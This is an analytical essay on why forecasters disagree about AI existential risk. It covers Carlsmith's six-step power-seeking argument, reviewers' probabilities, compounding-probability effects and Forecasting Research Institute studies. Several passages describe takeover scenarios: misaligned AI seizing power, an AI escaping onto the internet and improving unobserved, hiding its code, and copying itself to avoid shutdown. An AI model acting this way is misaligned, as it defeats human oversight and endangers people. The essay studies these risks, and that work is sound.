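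The models sorted the premises into five kinds: facts about the present or past, forecasts, claims about what causes what, definitions, and value judgments. They also added premises that a guest's argument needed but the guest had left out. For example, when Yampolskiy said that safe superintelligence would require software that stayed free of bugs forever, they added the premise that nobody has ever written such software.

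This produced 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. The models compared each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one, leaving out pairs by the same speaker, and classified 82% of the 9,182 pairs as conclusions that one person could not consistently hold together. This suggests that skeptics and the concerned usually do disagree, though they may also often talk past each other. By the same test, only 37% of the pairs about AI and jobs conflicted, and 26% of those about AI and human relationships.

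The models then searched for premises that conflicted. Settling one disagreement can also settle others, so they tried to identify the "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers agreed about everything else. If each kind of premise caused disagreements in proportion to how often it appeared, the two columns below would match.

| Kind of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
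|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present or past fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgment | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definition | 5.5% | 4.0% |

Forecasts and causal claims account for about two-thirds of the root disagreements. Factual claims make up the largest share of what guests said, but less than a fifth of the root disagreements. We would expect this if the five assumptions are behind the dispute, because all five are mainly about what AI will do and what effects it will have.

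### LeCun against Yampolskiy

LeCun concluded that people overstate the catastrophic risks from AI, and that gradual development and countermeasures can manage them. Yampolskiy concluded that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence, any more than they can build a perpetual motion machine. He argued that developers would have to write the most complex software ever with no bugs, and keep it bug-free for a hundred years or more while it modified itself. Even then, he argued, the system could hide parts of its code elsewhere.

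The models found seven disagreements between these arguments and classified three as roots. The most important was whether superintelligence will emerge gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. The models traced four others to it, including whether rules such as obeying humans can reliably hold and whether better AI will also be safer. LeCun and Yampolskiy also disagreed about whether good AIs could defeat a rogue one in time to recover, and whether the long history of countermeasures to new technologies applies to a danger that allows no second chance.

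This map is useful, but parts of it look wrong. Even if Yampolskiy came to agree that progress will be gradual, he could still say that nobody can fully verify software that rewrites itself. His doubts about alignment don't depend on speed, so the models probably shouldn't have treated them as a consequence of it. The two disagreements about recovery, however, are nearly the same. The men also set different standards, since LeCun says that people can manage the risk, while Yampolskiy asks for a guarantee. Nobody can guarantee that an airliner won't crash, but most people would call the risk of flying well managed. Part of their dispute is therefore about how much safety is enough when a failure might be irreversible.

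The broad pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages, because the models often disagreed about these classifications. DeepSeek and Claude located a conflict in exactly the same premises only about 60% of the time, and in 27.5% of cases at least one of them differed from the final decision about whether a disagreement was a root. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but they compared the arguments with the models' summaries, not the original conversations, and did not check the later steps that produced the table.

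The guests' arguments may also not represent the views of AI researchers in 2026, because Fridman chose whom to invite and some of the interviews are eight years old. Popular speakers and theatrical arguments may be overrepresented. Pessimists gave somewhat longer arguments than optimists, averaging 5.85 premises compared with 5.47, possibly because they felt they had more to explain.

Another limitation matters more for understanding the dispute: the five categories have no separate place for disagreements about what justifies a belief, as Koçak and colleagues acknowledge. The investor Marc Andreessen told Fridman that arguments for existential risk make no testable predictions and are closer to religion than science. Yudkowsky, in his own interview, described step by step how an AI might find security flaws, escape onto the internet and improve itself unobserved. The models classified their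 root disagreement over testability as one about present facts. But Andreessen could accept that every step is possible and still say that a story isn't evidence. Disagreements about what justifies a belief may therefore be more important than they appear in the table.

### The small role of moral values

Value judgments were the root of only about 11% of the disagreements over existential risk, compared with nearly 30% in the debate over AI and human relationships. In that debate, one guest can accept that chatbots make people feel less lonely, and another can reply that this isn't real companionship. LeCun and Yampolskiy don't differ in this way, since both treat human extinction as unacceptable.

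Podcast guests might leave their deepest values unspoken. To allow for this, the models also recorded value judgments that speakers only implied, which made up 42.5% of the total. They could still have missed values that left no trace in the argument. But we should expect values to matter little here anyway, because how bad an event would be has no bearing on how likely it is, so two people can disagree completely about what we owe to future generations and both put the existential risk at 10%.

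Field's survey supports the same conclusion. A majority of respondents (57%) agreed that some AIs, now or in the future, may have a welfare that we should care about, but this moral belief had little connection with their other answers about AI.

Values affect what people decide to do about a given risk, as Bostrom and Häggström's dispute over whose interests to count showed. They can also affect what people count as a catastrophe. Someone who would welcome AI systems as humanity's successors might give a low probability of existential catastrophe while expecting the same events as someone who gives a high one. But the view that such a succession would be welcome seems too rare to explain much of the disagreement among researchers.

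### How much does the speed of progress matter?

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel provides an estimate of how much assumptions about the speed of AI progress affect forecasts of catastrophe. Its members considered two scenarios for 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Panel members then estimated the probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years. The median expert gave a 2% chance of this happening by 2100 if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. By 2050, the figures were 1% and 5%.

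A fivefold difference is large, but it isn't enough to explain the whole dispute. Suppose for simplicity that these are the only two possibilities, and that two people accept the median expert's figures. One thinks there is a 10% chance of rapid progress, and the other thinks there is a 90% chance:

10% × 10% + 90% × 2% = 2.8%

90% × 10% + 10% × 2% = 9.2%

They disagree almost completely about the next few years of AI, yet their risk estimates differ by a factor of only about three. In AI Impacts' latest survey, the upper and lower quartiles of the risk estimates differed by a factor of 25. A person who was certain of rapid progress would still put the risk at 10%. To reach Yampolskiy's 99%, he would also have to be much more pessimistic than the median expert about alignment or about society's response. Because these probabilities multiply, moderate disagreements about a few of them can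 produce a very large difference in the final estimate.

The comparison probably understates how much AI's eventual capabilities matter. Slow progress before 2030 still leaves another seventy years for AI to overtake people, and most of the 2% may come from that possibility. Someone who thought AI would never be more than a good assistant would presumably give a much lower figure. The question also leaves out catastrophes in which people survive but permanently lose their power.

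With rapid progress, the median expert attributed 67% of all catastrophic risk to AI, compared with roughly 30% with slow progress. This comparison may exaggerate the effect of speed, because part of the difference could come from how people assign blame. Some panelists argued that AI is becoming so entangled with every kind of catastrophe that it is hard to imagine one without it. If AI were everywhere by 2030, a world war fought with its help might count as an AI-related catastrophe even if it would have happened anyway.

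Superforecasters may be less worried than experts because they expect slower progress. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, reported that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a median chance of about 2.1% that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, nearly the same as the 2% that experts gave in 2026 for a world with slow progress.

However, the two groups now expect AGI at about the same time. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median superforecaster expected it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The survey counted AI as AGI only if it outperformed 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. If superforecasters are still less worried than experts, the two groups probably disagree about what will happen after AGI arrives.

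## How can modest differences in assumptions produce very different estimates?

Suppose AI could cause an existential catastrophe only if six things happened in turn, and two people estimate the chance of each. One always answers 90% and the other always answers 30%, so they differ by a factor of three at every step. To find the chance that all six things happen, each person multiplies his six answers:

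0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 53%

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 ≈ 0.07%

The first estimate is 729 times the second, because every step triples the gap.

Smaller differences can also have large effects when the probabilities of several steps are multiplied together. Someone who assigns about 79% to each of six steps would reach an overall estimate of about 25%, while someone who assigns about 46% to each would reach about 1%. Those estimates are the quartiles in AI Impacts' latest survey. If the two people discussed only one step, their disagreement would seem fairly mild.

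Multiplying works only if each answer is a conditional probability, meaning the chance that a step happens if all the earlier ones have. For two steps, the rule is:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A)

If a gardener thinks there is a 20% chance of a storm tonight, and a 50% chance that a storm would blow down his fence, he should put the chance that a storm comes and blows it down at 10%. How often the fence falls on calm nights doesn't affect that estimate.

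### Carlsmith's six steps

Joe Carlsmith applied this method to AI while working at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on existential risk. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, looked at one kind of catastrophe, in which misaligned AI systems take power from humanity by 2070. He split it into six steps and gave a probability for each:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science or strategy, and that make plans and understand how power over people would help them (65%).
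2. People have strong incentives to build such systems (80%).
3. It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will, but that still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of the systems people put to use do seek power in this way, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. Their power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost its power (40%).
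6. This loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

65% × 80% × 40% × 65% × 40% × 95% ≈ 5%

Each percentage assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. The 40% at step 5 is Carlsmith's estimate of the chance that AI will disempower humanity in a world where it has already done as much damage as six Hurricane Katrinas. He thought such a world would be in serious trouble but might still get the problem under control. His overall estimate, which doesn't assume the earlier steps have happened, is about 5%.

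In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He gave only the new total, but small changes to several steps could have doubled his earlier estimate. For example, he could have raised steps 1 and 4 to 75%, step 2 to 92%, and steps 3 and 5 to 46%.

### Where the reviewers disagree

Open Philanthropy asked people to review Carlsmith's report, and twelve of them let it publish their comments and probabilities. It had approached some of them because it expected them to disagree with Carlsmith, so their estimates probably vary more than a random group's would. The philosopher David Thorstad put the risk at 0.00002%, or one in five million. The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel put it at 0.4%, the philosopher Christian Tarsney at 3.5%, Neel Nanda at 9%, and Daniel Kokotajlo at 65%.

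Nate Soares gave the highest estimate. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he used a three-step version of the argument and gave the steps probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He thought even this was somewhat too low. He also gave quick answers to the original six steps, so they can be compared with those of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a reviewer who put the risk at 0.5%.

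| Step | Aschenbrenner | Soares | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems by 2070 | 25% | 85% | 3.4 |
| 2. They have strong incentives to | 80% | 100% | 1.25 |
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build | 40% | 90% | 2.25 |
| 4. Some systems seek power and do great damage | 65% | 95% | 1.5 |
| 5. Humanity permanently loses its power | 20% | 95% | 4.75 |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 50% | 100% | 2 |
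| All six | 0.5% | 69% | 133 |

Aschenbrenner and Soares never differ by more than a factor of five on a single step, but their total estimates differ by a factor of 133. Steps 1 and 5 contribute the most to this gap. If Aschenbrenner accepted Soares's answers at those two steps and kept his own at the other four, his estimate would rise from 0.5% to about 8%.

At step 5, they disagree about whether people could stop AI systems that had already begun to seize power. Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, argued that a misaligned AI would face many rivals, including other AIs, that this competition would keep it in check as it does China and Amazon, and that governments could bomb its data centers if necessary. Carlsmith replied that humans also compete with each other, but this hasn't given chimpanzees any power over their future. Soares thought that few AIs would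 be able to do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone, so people would rarely have a chance to recover.

Aschenbrenner wrote that he disagreed with Carlsmith mainly about whether people could correct the problem and whether failing to correct it would be a catastrophe. His probabilities for these two steps, 5 and 6, were each about half of Carlsmith's. But he also gave 25% at step 1, where Carlsmith gave 65%, and this difference lowered his final estimate more than either of the others. People may not notice which of their assumptions affects their estimate most.

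Thorstad's estimate is an exception because it comes from large disagreements. He gave 0.1% at step 3 and 0.5% at step 5, while Carlsmith gave 40% at both. With Carlsmith's figures at those two steps, Thorstad's total would have been about 0.7%, more than 30,000 times as high. He wanted a better argument that AI systems would seek power at all. His later paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, raises five problems with mathematical results that people use to support that claim.

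Superforecasters seem to differ from Carlsmith mainly over what happens after people can build dangerous systems. In 2023, the forecasting company Good Judgment asked a group of them about the same six steps. Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, reports that their median answers to the first three were 80%, 90% and 58%, all higher than his. These multiply to 42%, twice his 21%. But for the last three steps they gave 25%, 5% and 40%, compared with his 65%, 40% and 95%. They put the overall risk at 1%.

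Some of the differences may come from how people understood the steps. Garfinkel, answering the same *Alignment report reviewer questions*, was unsure what would count as humanity losing its power. He asked whether a world run by computer copies of human brains would count, and could see a case for either answer. Carlsmith acknowledged that people who give different answers to one of his steps may understand it differently. He also thought the superforecasters' answer to step 6 was largely an ethical judgment, not a forecast.

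### Why answers to different steps move together

If a person's answers to different steps were unrelated, high answers would usually offset low ones. Suppose people toss a coin at each of six steps, answer 90% for heads and 30% for tails, and multiply their answers together. About 78% would get two to four heads, and their estimates would range from 0.7% to 6%. Only one in 64 would reach 53%, and one in 64 would end up at 0.07%. If they instead tossed the coin once and gave the same answer at every step, half would end up at 53% and half at 0.07%.

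The reviewers fall between these two cases. Soares, Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who later wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, all gave at least 65% at every step and had the three highest overall estimates. Other reviewers gave high probabilities at some steps and low ones at others. An anonymous software engineer gave 90% at steps 1 and 5 but only 10% at step 4, while the philosopher David Wallace gave 95% at step 4 but only 10% at step 1. Both put the overall risk at 2%.

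Estimates for different steps rise and fall together partly because a single belief can reasonably affect several of them. Someone who thinks companies and governments are careless will expect them to release unsafe systems, ignore the first accidents and respond badly to the later ones. Someone who expects AI to improve very suddenly will think there is less time to make it safe and less chance of recovering from a failure.

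In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith mentioned both of these beliefs and added a third, that Yudkowsky is "right about stuff in general." He thought the difficulty of alignment had no obvious connection with when powerful AI will arrive or how well governments will respond. Someone who is pessimistic about all three may trust the same people on all three, which would make their answers less independent than they look. Carlsmith had a similar worry about himself, because most of the people he talked to about AI were friends and colleagues already concerned about it.

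A person's general outlook can also change from day to day. Carlsmith's best estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. He got about 1% when he used low but plausible answers at every step, and about 40% when he used high but plausible ones.

### Does splitting a question into steps bias the answer?

Yudkowsky thinks that people who multiply the probabilities of a long series of steps usually get an estimate that is too low, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia he helped found, illustrates it with a forecast about Donald Trump. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and so about 2% overall. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied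 a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 75%.

Arbital gives several reasons for this kind of mistake. People find it hard to imagine how much they would change their minds if the early steps really happened. After passing four stages, Trump was a much stronger candidate than Silver had imagined in 2015. People are also reluctant to give very high probabilities, so adding steps can make almost anything look unlikely. And some steps may turn out to be unnecessary. Silver's last stage was a fight at the party convention, which never took place because Trump had already won enough delegates.

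Soares thought Carlsmith had made the same mistake. He pointed out that people who want to seem reasonably uncertain tend to give answers near 50%. Multiplying six such answers gives 1.6% and multiplying three gives 12.5%, whatever the question is about. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two. Soares's own estimate of the same danger also fell, from 77% with three steps to 69% with six.

Carlsmith had anticipated this objection and tried a version with three steps. He again got about 5%, but this is a weak check because he deliberately kept his answers consistent. The superforecasters put the overall risk at 1%, but their median answers to the six steps multiply to only about 0.2%, which is another possible sign of bias. However, multiplying a group's median answers doesn't necessarily give the median of its members' totals, so this gap could exist even if every superforecaster multiplied correctly.

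Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid, and if they are accurate, splitting the question into more steps won't change the result. Some outcomes do depend on many things, and anyone who refused to multiply would overestimate their probability. In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith gave the example of a prediction that you will win the lottery and shortly afterward be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you.

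People often mistakenly find a detailed prediction more convincing than a simple one. Yudkowsky's *Burdensome Details* describes an experiment in which people ranked predictions about President Reagan, and 68% thought he was more likely to support unwed mothers and cut funding for local governments than to support unwed mothers at all. The combination cannot be more likely, because he could not do both without supporting unwed mothers. A vivid story about an AI that escapes, hides and takes over may likewise seem more probable than it should.

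Carlsmith had this doubt about his own argument, which felt to him like "a very specific way things could go". He thought such visions of the future were usually wrong. Silver's forecast doesn't refute that. People remember it because Trump won, but more than a dozen other Republicans ran that year and failed. Arbital concedes that Silver may have been right to start with a low probability, and criticizes him mainly for not planning to raise it enough if Trump passed the early stages.

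### What must go wrong, or what must go right?

Soares also objected that Carlsmith asked what must go wrong for AI to cause a catastrophe, but not what must go right for humanity to survive. Soares suggested that survival might require at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and researchers who took the problem seriously and were competent to solve it. If these conditions had chances of 50%, 75% and 60%, multiplying them would give only a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares said these weren't his own figures.

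The same cautious habits can produce opposite conclusions. Someone who gives a 50% chance to each of six things that must all go wrong for a catastrophe to happen will put the risk at 1.6%. If they instead give a 50% chance to each of six things that must all go right to prevent one, they will put it at 98.4%.

People who think every safeguard against an AI disaster will probably work can still estimate a high overall risk, and small differences in their confidence can change that estimate a lot. Suppose humanity needs six safeguards to avoid disaster, and each is 90% likely to hold if the others have. The chance that they all hold is 53%, which leaves a 47% chance of disaster. If each safeguard were 98% likely to hold, the chance of disaster would be about 11%, roughly a quarter as high.

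Whether this calculation is right depends on whether the safeguards can back each other up. Imagine a building with six locks, each with an independent 10% chance of failing. If all six are on one door, a burglar gets in only if they all fail, a one-in-a-million chance. If each lock is on a separate door, a single failure lets the burglar in, and the chance of that is 47%.

People who are concerned tend to see humanity's position as like the building with six doors, while skeptics tend to see it as like the one with six locks on one door. If tests fail to reveal a dangerous system, rival AIs or governments might still contain it, in which case the tests are only one of several locks. But if nobody can contain a sufficiently capable system, one bad release could be fatal. The choice between the two calculations therefore partly repeats the disagreement between Aschenbrenner and Soares at step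 5.

Neither list is a set of strict requirements. Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive without meeting all three of Soares's conditions, since mediocre researchers could perhaps solve an easy problem. He also accepted that AI could cause a catastrophe without all six of his own steps, though he thought they covered most of the risk. Soares thought the routes they left out mattered more than Carlsmith did, and that splitting the question this way had made Carlsmith's estimate much too low.

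Adding routes to disaster, any one of which would be enough, can also bias an estimate, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out. Suppose there were ten independent ways for AI to cause a catastrophe. Someone who gave each a 7% chance would put the total risk at about 52%, while someone who gave each a 2% chance would put it at about 18%. Few people can reliably tell a 2% chance from a 7% chance when thinking about something that has never happened.

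### How much can multiplication explain?

Soares and Aschenbrenner gave defensible answers at every step, yet their totals differed by a factor of 133. So two people can reach very different estimates without either being foolish or dishonest. But this doesn't prove that most gaps between skeptics and the concerned arose this way. Thorstad's estimate depends mainly on two extreme answers, and most people who state a p(doom) probably didn't get it by multiplying probabilities.

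Some people may work backward, starting with a feeling that AI is or isn't very dangerous and then choosing answers that fit. The reviews can't rule this out, because they don't show whether each person thought of the steps or the total first. Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to about 44%, but he put the risk at 65%. He shared Soares's worry about multiplying steps, so he may have had a good reason to go higher, but he clearly didn't get his estimate from the six answers alone.

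Multiplying probabilities also magnifies bias. Suppose a researcher would assign 70% to each of six steps if he had no stake in the result, but his interests lead him to assign 60%. His estimate falls from about 12% to 5%, though he probably wouldn't notice anything wrong with any one of his answers.

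## What happened when the two sides studied each other's arguments?

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice had people who disagree about AI discuss it at length, and both times the two sides finished almost as far apart as they had started. The first discussion was its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters took part from June to October 2022. For the second, in the spring of 2023, it brought together 22 people it had chosen because they disagreed strongly about AI. If people disagreed mainly because they hadn't heard each other out, these discussions should have brought them closer.

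### A tournament with prizes for persuasion

The tournament had four stages. Participants forecast alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. Hadshar explains that the organizers gave prizes for written rationales because they wanted participants to make each other's forecasts more accurate as well as their own.

Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked in time to award prizes, so for questions about the years after 2030 the organizers used a method called reciprocal scoring, which scored participants on how accurately they predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. High scorers were less worried about AI. The top fifth of superforecasters gave a median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 of 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. For experts, the figures were 0.24% and 3%,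 though only five experts were in the top fifth. High scores may reflect social circles more than good judgment. Superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small group whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side moved the other much in four months of discussion. The final median estimates of the risk of extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, were 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts. The researchers say this lack of movement would be puzzling if the participants had been carefully weighing evidence. Someone who respects another forecaster should treat that person's estimate as evidence, as Hinton did when he lowered his own public figure. The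 researchers think the result is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and do so more freely when nobody will soon prove them wrong.

They offer two facts in support. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and they overestimated how worried other people were. The first is weak evidence, because someone who expects dangerous AI in 2060 has no reason to make unusual forecasts about 2024. The second fits their explanation better, though people who mostly talk to worried colleagues could make the same mistake honestly.

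After the tournament, the organizers asked participants to suppose that AGI had arrived by 2070, meaning that cheap AI could fully replace human labor or had changed the world just as profoundly. Among those who answered, superforecasters raised their median chance of extinction by 2100 from about 0.2% to 1%, and experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%, which was still six times the superforecasters' estimate. For extinction by 2200, the medians were 3% and 7%. This suggests that the two groups disagree less about the more distant future, though the comparison is rough because the later questions did not specify AI as the cause.

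Some people thought the tournament had been a poor test. Scott Alexander, in *The Extinction Tournament* on his blog Astral Codex Ten, suspected that many participants had never really encountered the arguments about AI before, and that a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, was too little to absorb them. Peter McCluskey, who took part, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning.

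### Eleven skeptics and eleven concerned

The institute designed its second study partly to answer these criticisms. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the study as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It lasted eight weeks, from April 1 to May 31, 2023.

The organizers recruited nine superforecasters and two experts from the tournament as the skeptics. All 11 had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and had explained their reasoning well. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI, and the organizers expected them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended people for this group, and the organizers then searched more widely.

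Participants debated on an online forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other side, where they summarized each other's views and looked for cruxes. The organizers paid them by the hour, for up to ten hours a week. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. This was partly because the skeptics also read a series of essays on AI by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy and could question AI risk experts in three seminars. The organizers therefore did more to teach the skeptics the case for concern than to teach the concerned participants the case against it.

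This is how their estimates of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 changed:

| | Skeptics, start | Skeptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The skeptics' median risk estimate rose slightly while their mean fell, so as a group they did not clearly become more or less worried. Five of them raised their estimates and four lowered them. Six of the concerned participants lowered theirs and none raised them, but the skeptics had little to do with this. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians and the public were starting to pay attention to AI. Three of the six said they had become less worried because of how policymakers or society were responding to AI. One had learned more about how often other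 species died out after humans appeared, and one gave no reason.

The sixth had come to think that AI might take over without causing an existential catastrophe as the study defined it. The definition required either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy under $1 trillion a year. A future in which billions of people lived comfortably but had permanently lost their power would not count. If the question had included that outcome, as AI Impacts' surveys do, this person's estimate might not have fallen.

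The median of 11 answers is the sixth-highest, so one person can move it. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%. One member made the same change, explaining that people were taking the risk more seriously than expected. The fall in the median is therefore very weak evidence that debate narrows disagreement.

Participants who trusted the other side as much as their own would have moved much further. The ordinary average of 25% and 0.1% is about 12.5%. The geometric mean of the odds, another common way to combine forecasts, gives about 1.8%. Neither group's median was close to either figure.

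People in other fields also rarely give up their position after an adversarial collaboration. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of participants in such projects said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated. It also found that scholars often came away with a more nuanced understanding of the problem. But unlike scholars who disagree about an existing phenomenon, people who disagree about what AI will do by 2100 can't run an experiment on it together.

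The way the organizers chose participants also made agreement unlikely. The skeptics still put the risk below 1% after months of argument in the tournament, and anyone who had been persuaded to go higher could not join as a skeptic. The organizers left out people with intermediate views, who might have been easier to persuade. The study therefore shows how hard it is to change the minds of people with settled and opposite views, but not how a typical AI researcher would respond to 80 hours of argument. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) published a peer-reviewed version in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, and replaced "potential and pitfalls" in the subtitle with "limits".

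### Did they misunderstand each other?

At the end of the project, the organizers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, to see whether people could explain views they didn't share. The concerned participants correctly reported that skeptics think many things would have to go wrong at once, that killing everyone is very hard, that the case for concern is mostly theoretical, and that people have controlled dangerous technologies before. The skeptics correctly reported that the concerned group thinks alignment is technically difficult, that AI is improving faster than expected, that instrumental convergence is likely, and that competition makes companies careless.

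Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence that ignorance or misunderstanding did not cause the groups' disagreement. That seems about right, since the summaries matched well and these people had far more time to understand each other than survey respondents or podcast guests do. But someone can repeat an argument accurately without appreciating why others find it convincing. Some participants also said the other side was misunderstanding their arguments or getting facts wrong.

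A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's own summary of the study pointed out that the skeptics' summaries of the case for concern left out the first argument on the concerned group's list. This was the argument that many things must go right for humanity to survive, which Soares had also made to Carlsmith. The omission could matter because this argument can lead to very high estimates. However, only one concerned participant is quoted supporting it, so it may not have been central to the group's case.

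### How much is a crux worth?

Another possible explanation is that the two sides expect different things to happen in the next few years. If so, they should agree much more once those years have passed. Participants and organizers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, most of which would be resolved by 2030, and the organizers turned the best into forecasting questions. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how worried they would be if it happened. The organizers then calculated how worried each participant should be if it didn't.

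A valuable crux is one that could easily turn out either way and would change a person's mind. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the risk of existential catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will be able to copy itself and avoid being shut down. If that happens, she will raise her estimate to 28%. If it doesn't, she should lower it to about 15.7%, because her two possible future estimates, weighted by their probabilities, have to average 20%:

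35% × 28% + 65% × 15.7% ≈ 20%

Alice therefore has a 35% chance of moving up by 8 points and a 65% chance of moving down by 4.3. The average size of the change is:

35% × 8 + 65% × 4.3 ≈ 5.6 points

The study's official measure uses logarithms, so a change from 0.1% to 0.2% can count for more than one from 15% to 18%. By that measure, learning the answer would remove about 2% of Alice's uncertainty about whether AI will cause a catastrophe. The concerned group's highest-ranked questions would reduce its members' uncertainty by about the same amount. The median for each person's own best question was about 5% among the concerned and 10% among the skeptics.

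Skeptics can't expect to change their minds very much. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently believe there is more than a 10% chance that they will raise their estimate to 1% or higher by 2030, because a 10% chance of a 1% risk already comes to 0.1%.

A crux that matters to each side separately may still not narrow their disagreement. To measure how much each question would do so, the organizers compared every skeptic with every concerned participant, making 121 pairs. The best question was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. It was the most useful question for 49 of the pairs.

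Two participants, whom the organizers call Blake and Yael, show how this works. Blake thought there was a 15% chance that evaluators would find these abilities, and Yael thought there was a 31.5% chance. Their estimates of the existential risk were:

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 2023 | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
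| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The organizers combined Blake's and Yael's forecasts into a single 22.2% chance that evaluators would find the abilities. On that basis, the expected gap after 2030 is:

22.2% × 30.3 + 77.8% × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

One of the best cruxes in the study would bring Blake and Yael only about one point closer. The logarithmic measure gives a similar result, a reduction of about 5%. If evaluators find these abilities, the gap in percentage points will widen, because Yael will become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. The gap would narrow only if years passed without such a finding.

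Even this small improvement depends on Blake and Yael disagreeing about what evaluators will find. If Blake had also thought the chance was 31.5%, the expected gap would have stayed at 22.7 points. When two people agree about how likely a piece of evidence is, and it wouldn't change which of them is more worried, they should expect the gap between them to stay the same on average.

Most other questions were less useful. The median person in either group would not have changed their estimate based on whether American economic growth averaged at least 4% a year, or whether the government required companies to test AI before release. The most useful question for skeptics was whether, in 2030, the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Soares and Nanda,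 would say that their estimates had halved. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 6%, while the median skeptic's would stay the same.

Each group would therefore learn most when people like its own members changed their minds. This could be loyalty, but it could also be sensible. If Nanda halved his estimate, someone who trusts his judgment would reasonably assume that he had learned something important.

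These results count against the idea that the two sides disagree mainly about the next few years, but they don't rule out a larger role for short-term expectations. The organizers asked about one event at a time, and several surprises together could change people's minds much more. There may also be better cruxes that nobody in the study thought of. With so few participants, chance could explain most of the differences in how the questions ranked.

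### Agreement about the next thousand years

The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. So the skeptics were not assuming that AI would stop improving.

They disagreed about what would follow. The organizers asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 among the concerned participants and 2450 among the skeptics. Some skeptics said that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, and that a long list of tasks would probably still require humans. These are reasonable grounds for expecting a delay, but they don't obviously explain one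 of more than three centuries. The organizers say this gap in the skeptics' timelines needs more research.

When the organizers asked about severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, the median skeptic gave a 30% chance and the median concerned participant gave 40%. Severe harm included extinction, the loss of half the human population, or average well-being falling below 4 on a 10-point scale. A skeptic the organizers call James said his view would be substantially different if the question were about the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century.

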